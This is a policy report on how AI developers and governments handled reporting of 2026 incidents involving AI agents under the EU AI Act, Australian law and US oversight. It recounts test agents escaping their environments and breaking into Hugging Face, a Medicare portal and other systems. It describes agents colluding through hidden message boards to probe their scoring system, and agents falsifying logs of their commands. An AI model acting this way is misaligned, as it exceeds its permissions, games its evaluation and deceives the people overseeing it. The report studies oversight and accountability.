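Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The company must keep test results in its technical documentation and give them to the AI Office on request, but Article 55 sets no date for handing them over.

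The Code of Practice turns this into a report that the company sends without being asked. Independent experts wrote the Code, which appeared on 10 July 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The company's report on each model must include:

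- the model's capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it and how it expects people to use it
- the results of the tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had, and any reports by the external testers
- the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable
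- the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

The AI Office can use the random samples to check a company's interpretation of its own tests. The raw data that the Future of Life Institute wanted from US developers would allow the same kind of check.

The AI Office must receive the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. US secrecy rules could therefore prevent US developers from giving the AI Office part of a finding about cyberattacks or weapons.

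The report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must first send an interim report explaining why it went ahead with the release. OpenAI, a signatory, released Astra on 3 September 2026. If the model became available in the EU that day, OpenAI had to send the AI Office at least an interim report by then and the full report by 24 September.

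The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for release no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident or new test results. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office should therefore learn about a capability discovered after release even if nobody has misused it.

### What the company still decides

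Each signatory sets its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, then judges whether the model meets them. The Code sets no minimum share of harmful requests that a model must refuse, so it would not settle a dispute over Astra's safeguards. But the AI Office can see the signatory's reasoning and test data, which makes the judgement easier to challenge.

Signatories must normally also use independent external evaluators. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. Signatories choose the evaluators but must tell the AI Office how much access the evaluators had.

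The biggest gap is that the deadline for the model report depends on when the model is released, not on when the company discovers a capability. OpenAI made its first finding on Astra in early August, but the Code gave it until September to send the report. A company that discovered a dangerous capability in a model it used only internally might never have to send a model report. The AI Office could still ask about such a model, but it would need a reason to do so.

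### Incident deadlines

The Code sets a separate deadline for each type of harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
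| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it is only reasonably likely that its model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. US state deadlines for a first report range from 24 hours to 15 days.

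The Act requires incident reports only "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers the harms in the table except cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that a breach that caused no damage was not a serious incident. Signatories also have some discretion because, as Latham & Watkins observe, the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open.

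OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but filed no report on RubyGems, a software package registry that independent researchers accused its agents of targeting in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* concluded that the company might be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws on RubyGems.

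It is less clear whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which thousands of its agents used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says it did, citing the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, but Euractiv later wrote that it had not. In remarks quoted in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), Regnier confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but did not name the incident. He may have meant the Hugging Face incident.

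Outside researchers discovered the use of the wiki, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious incidents, which the EU does not require. The AI Office has other sources of information, including tips from employees and complaints from companies that build products on the models.

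### Companies that did not sign

The Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

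A company that refuses to sign the Code must still notify the Commission of its models, evaluate them, report serious incidents, and show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the Code's and warned them to expect more requests for information and access.

The Act lets companies rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. It reserves the formal presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company complies with the law, for companies that meet official European technical standards. CSET slightly overstates the advantage of signing the Code by describing it as a presumption of conformity.

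### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a contained test and attacks real systems, as happened at Hugging Face.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that an internal research model it had never released was chiefly responsible for that attack. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, pointed out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If every model in a breakout were unreleased, the company would have a stronger case for not reporting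 it.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* relays a Euronews report in which an unnamed Commission official took a broader view of the Act, saying it can apply once a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. That fits the purpose of the exemption, which makes most sense for tests that stay inside the laboratory. But the exemption as worded depends on whether the model is on the market, and a court might hold the Commission to that wording. The same doubt applies to capability findings, because the most worrying results often come from models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

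### The Commission's powers

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Companies have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalise them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* gives the Commission the following powers.

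| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an online interface or to its source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary; it can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
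| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the company breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence |

A company can also be fined if it ignores a request, refuses access to its model or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Unlike the penalties the EPA could seek from DuPont, the fine does not grow by a fixed amount for each day a breach continues, but the Commission must take the breach's duration into account.

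The AI Office needs staff and equipment, as well as legal power, to evaluate a model. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has also drafted rules on how it will choose independent experts and conduct fining procedures. Until the AI Office can run demanding tests itself, it will depend heavily on what the companies send.

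### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because Euractiv had reported on the requests by 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

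More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. A second set, on safety and security, went only to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close contact with some companies. Other reports, including Arab 48's, describe all 30 or more requests as concerning safety, which probably overstates how many companies had to answer safety questions.

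The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The answers could help the AI Office judge how much to trust a model report, but the published accounts do not mention any demand for the results of particular capability tests.

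It is unclear how binding the letters were. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the AI Office, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, for some AI systems a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, has no separate category of simple requests and requires the company to supply the information. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send an unresponsive company a second request before it could impose a fine. The Commission therefore seems to have started with a milder demand than it could have made under Article 91.

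In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about their models' attacks during cybersecurity tests. According to Hardwareluxx, it considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the request as an investigation and reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. At that point the Commission had not found that either company had broken the law and was still reviewing the replies to its August letters.

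### What reaches governments and the European Parliament

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security, and Article 55 applies the same rules to everything companies submit under their safety duties. Signatories publish summaries of their model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they can leave out sensitive details.

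National governments have several ways to learn more. Companies must send incident reports to the AI Office and, where "appropriate", to national authorities. The Act does not define when that is. Each member state has a representative on the European AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before evaluating a model. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

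The Parliament has no representative on the Board, and the articles on notification, incident reports and information requests do not list it as a recipient. The Commission must send the Parliament periodic evaluations of the Act, but these cover how the law works, not what particular models can do.

Members of the European Parliament can use their general powers instead. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to answer their questions, but not to release a confidential document with the answer. Members can also request documents under the EU's public access law, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation. A 2010 framework agreement between Parliament and the Commission let committee chairs ask for confidential information, which would be a more promising way to get a model report.

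The Commission's public answers have given members little information. It did not name the companies that received its August requests, and Regnier would not say when OpenAI's incident report had arrived. Without that date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI could tell whether the company had reported "without undue delay".

Lawmakers have been debating whether to extend the Act to models still in testing, according to MLex. To decide, they would need to know how many reported incidents involved unreleased models and how often companies had relied on the exemption. The Commission could probably give them those totals without revealing trade secrets or the details of an attack.

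## What AI companies told governments about their 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. No US federal law required them to tell anyone, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act did, so the companies largely decided for themselves whom to notify and when. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after recognising it, but took about a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had got into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

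| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who learned of it, and when | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, though critics argue it had earlier warnings | Hugging Face found the attack itself; OpenAI told the public on 21 July and the EU's AI Office on an undisclosed date | EU AI Act, if it covers models under test; California considered the attack below its threshold |
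| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September; the prime minister told the public on 24 September | At the company's discretion in Australia |
| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | EU AI Act, if it covers models under test; no US federal duty |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | The police heard in early October | No US federal duty |

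### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report (OpenAI, 2026). In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference to work out how the company learned this. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

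On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the attack. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, but OpenAI might have kept quiet about who was behind it. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, would assess how the agents had behaved. On 5 August it revealed that the agents had used a secret message board, and on 26 August it published a 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

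It is harder to establish when OpenAI first knew that something was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue even though it knew its agents were misbehaving.

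For any deadline that starts at discovery, it matters whether a company knew that its agents had attacked another company or had only been warned that they could escape a test. If the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report the attack to the AI Office.

OpenAI could probably have found out about the attack sooner. According to its technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company ran these tests with reduced safeguards.

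### What the outside reviewers could check

METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood had spent six days at the company, and METR accepted no payment for the work, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the system that scored their performance worked.

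OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. The reviewers did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the attack or determine when it learned of the agents' behaviour, so their analysis is good evidence of what the agents did but not of whether OpenAI told others promptly. Hawley also complained that the reviewers could not question the internal model responsible for 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

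Some agents had tried to change or hide the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had made it look as though they had run different commands. METR described this as small-scale, but it complicates any incident report that a company compiles from its logs. An agency that receives such a report may need to know how the company verified the logs.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. If it also volunteered a report to Cal OES, the public might not know, because California keeps such reports confidential.

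### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other cases in which its agents had done things it did not intend. On 11 August it found one in Australia, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). On 18 June an internal agent researching medical spending had failed to get the data it was looking for from another government body, and had then broken into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal held no individual patient records.

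Emails and text messages that the government later released show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 19 June in Australian time and reports that OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September. OpenAI used an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon.

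The email described a "security vulnerability", and staff first treated it as one. On 14 September the agency's head of information security told colleagues that his team was investigating a possible vulnerability. The team confirmed the flaw the next day and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

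OpenAI caused most of the 84-day gap between the intrusion and the email, but officials were also slow. A law that named a recipient for such reports, with staff on duty to read them, might have prevented much of the delay after 10 September. OpenAI also had better contacts in the government than the mailbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though it is unclear whether Altman knew of the intrusion then.

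Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Parliament received almost 100 pages of messages and emails about it on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. In the messages, government staff had worried that OpenAI might publicise the breach before they were ready. Without Payman's request, legislators would have had much less evidence of how long the news took to spread within the government.

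### What Australian law required

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government's plan to legislate suggests it also thinks existing law doesn't require notification.

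Nobody has tested whether the intrusion itself was a crime. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

A prosecution would have been difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, said that Australia has an offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, but that an AI agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had intent or knowledge, even though nobody had directed or foreseen what the agent did. A reporting duty would not raise this problem, because it would depend on what the company did after learning of the breach.

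### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI apologised on 29 September. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company would send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing. Kwon appeared before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to attend.

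Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. He said staff had chosen the mailbox because they thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

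Albanese had already said that OpenAI took "way too long" and that an email to a public mailbox was unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Checking the facts first had some merit, because a hasty warning might have caused needless alarm, and OpenAI told the agency in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, as companies do for serious incidents under the EU's Code. Waiting left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

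Kwon largely accepted the criticism. He told the committee that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. The week before the hearing, the company had taken no more than 48 hours to alert the New South Wales state government to another intrusion.

Finding such incidents is the harder problem. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was reviewing tests back to November 2025, searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. No agency could do this without the company's records, so a law with a short reporting deadline would still depend on how thoroughly the company searched.

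### Australia's response

The Australian government published 18 recommendations from a "rapid review" of the incident on 10 November and accepted them all. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting, but the text recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review created no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

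The recommended duty would include, but not be limited to, reporting misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its users' intentions) and cyber incidents by AI agents. It could therefore also cover findings of dangerous capabilities, although the examples are all of things that have already happened. Albanese also promised national standards by the end of 2026, with a proper way to notify the government, and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties.

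The review also recommended legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. The protection would follow Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. The review also asked officials to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. That offence could discourage the reporting that the protection is meant to encourage, because executives might fear prosecution, so the government would have to make clear how far the protection extends.

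Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable, arguing that companies this wealthy are almost impossible to fine enough. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders cannot compare the recommendations with the findings about OpenAI's delay.

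### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. MeriTalk reported that in three incidents, Anthropic's model Claude had reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. An outside company ran the environment. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest breach about three months or more after it happened.

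The announcement was voluntary, at least under US federal law. It is hard to judge whether it was prompt, because that depends on when Anthropic discovered each breach as well as when the breach happened.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, also appeared at the Sydney hearing. He said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government website like the one involving OpenAI. The committee seems to have had no evidence for this beyond Anthropic's statement. An agency with the power to inspect a sample of the transcripts could have tested the claim.

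### What Congress asked for

On 10 August, 23 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complaining that the company had "yet to release the relevant logs". They wanted to understand how the breaches had happened and whether Anthropic had been negligent. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, led this letter and a similar one to Altman. Neither executive had replied publicly by mid-August, according to MeriTalk.

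On the same day, 19 members asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange hearings with both men. Johnson's spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's questions. Casar's party was in the minority in the House, so its members could request hearings and documents but not compel them on their own.

Hawley, a Republican, had a stronger position because he chaired a subcommittee. In a six-page letter dated 9 September, he asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested its records on rogue AI activity by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. In a separate request that went beyond the attack, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess the risks of its models.

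OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to both senators in a statement to the Associated Press, saying the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Business Standard, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The statement did not address Hawley's complaint about what that report left out. OpenAI does not appear to have published answers to Hawley's 16 questions, though it may have sent them privately.

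Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Chris Painter, METR's president, urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several senators supported him but that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

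Hawley preferred to make companies pay for damage. He outlined a bill that would hold developers liable if they design agents recklessly, and would let prosecutors charge a company that knows its agents can commit crimes and fails to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent attacks, but on its own it might also discourage them from disclosing an attack that nobody else has noticed, as in the Medicare case. Adding a penalty for failing to report would make developers more willing to disclose attacks even when they expect to pay for the damage.

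In a September letter to House leaders, described by ExecutiveGov, ten House members from both parties argued that voluntary self-reporting was not enough. They noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face compromise for a week, and cited similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. They asked for votes on several bills, including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set public reporting standards for training data, algorithms and the data that models collect in use. As described, the act would not have required OpenAI to report either of its intrusions.

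California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September and asked the public for information about similar incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. The attorney general's November lawsuit alleged that OpenAI's answers had been inadequate.

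## The US government's unpublished AI test results in 2026

The US government also tests AI models itself. In June 2026, administration officials told its main testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing the results, and a new executive order set up a classified testing process without requiring anyone to inform Congress. That month, the Commerce Department also issued a directive that led Anthropic to disable two models over a security concern that the department did not disclose. Legislators and a campaign group then tried to find out more. There is good evidence that the administration kept test results and rules from the public, but much weaker evidence that it refused to give them to Congress.

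### What CAISI tested and published before June

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements provide for testing models before their release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

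The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

CAISI did publish evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited two of them, from September 2025 and May 2026, in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He credited CAISI with revealing significant security flaws, which allowed American businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese products.

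DeepSeek's models are open, so CAISI could test them without the company's help. CAISI needs the developer's consent to test a closed American model before release, and a developer may be less willing to cooperate if it expects the results to become public.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The process must include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director. The order does not name CAISI and gives its parent agency,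 NIST, only a consulting role.

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure
- help the government choose the partners that get early access

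An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The final order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The order does not require developers to report their own test results, even if they join the voluntary framework. OpenAI could therefore have kept its August findings about Astra to itself without breaching the order. The process also measures only cyber capabilities, so a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not bring the model under the framework. Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report tests for both dangers.

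Section 3 lets agencies share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention legislators. This omission does not forbid agencies from briefing Congress, and a committee can still ask for a briefing.

The NSA's role may give the two congressional intelligence committees a stronger claim to the results, because the agency's director must keep them informed of significant intelligence activities. Whether testing a commercial AI model counts as an intelligence activity is arguable. If it does, moving this work to the NSA would entitle the intelligence committees to be told about it, but would not entitle the committees that write most technology law.

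### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, which relied on unnamed sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction followed growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

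White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Transformer also reported the halt. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models.

The security concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold every result. CAISI could publish a model's overall rating, or confirm that it had tested the model, without helping an attacker much. There is also little security reason to keep results from legislators, who can receive classified information.

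The halt seems to have been incomplete. In July, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared on NIST's website. It was by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), the two bodies found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or for joint work with an ally. The Associated Press nevertheless reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

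### The British institute continued to publish

The UK institute (AISI) took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, and its work on American models also reached the public. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have reported vulnerabilities to the companies privately.

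Like CAISI, AISI has no direct power to regulate developers, so a stronger law does not explain the difference. But AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its money, even counting a government loan on top of CAISI's annual budget.

The British example weakens the argument that publication is too dangerous, because testers can evidently release some findings about powerful models. But when findings appear in a company's safety document, the company could leave out an embarrassing result unless the testers also published their own account.

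### The June directive to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the 2024 survey of AI developers, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government.

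BIS told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Five senators gave this account in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Private negotiations followed. On 26 June the department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

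The department cited a national security concern but did not say at the time what it was. The senators wrote that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". In July, the Congressional Research Service instead described the action as one against a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities".

Which explanation is correct matters because a developer may be able to repair a jailbreak in days, while a dangerous capability remains in the model even when its safeguards work. If the problem was a narrow jailbreak, a worldwide shutdown looks excessive, although BIS had ordered the developer only to exclude foreign nationals. Without the test results, outsiders cannot judge whether even that order was justified.

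It is also unclear how much the test results influenced the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the decision seems to have depended more on a struggle between senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. A committee investigating the directive would therefore need the record of the decision as well as the test results.

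The order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent BIS from using export controls, because the clause limits only what section 3 of the order authorises. BIS relied on a separate power that Congress had delegated to the executive branch. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used export controls in this way. The government could therefore shut off much of a developer's market at short notice, which may have made joining the voluntary framework feel less voluntary.

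### What legislators asked

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June and published the letter four days later. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He set no deadline and did not ask for any unpublished results.

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent nine questions to six senior officials, including the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce. They wanted to know:

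- what standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model
- which agencies and officials would evaluate models and make the decisions
- how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable capability
- whether independent experts could take part in the classified tests
- how a company could challenge a decision

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that the executive branch must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has delegated, but cited no law requiring notice of a directive like the one to Anthropic. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models.

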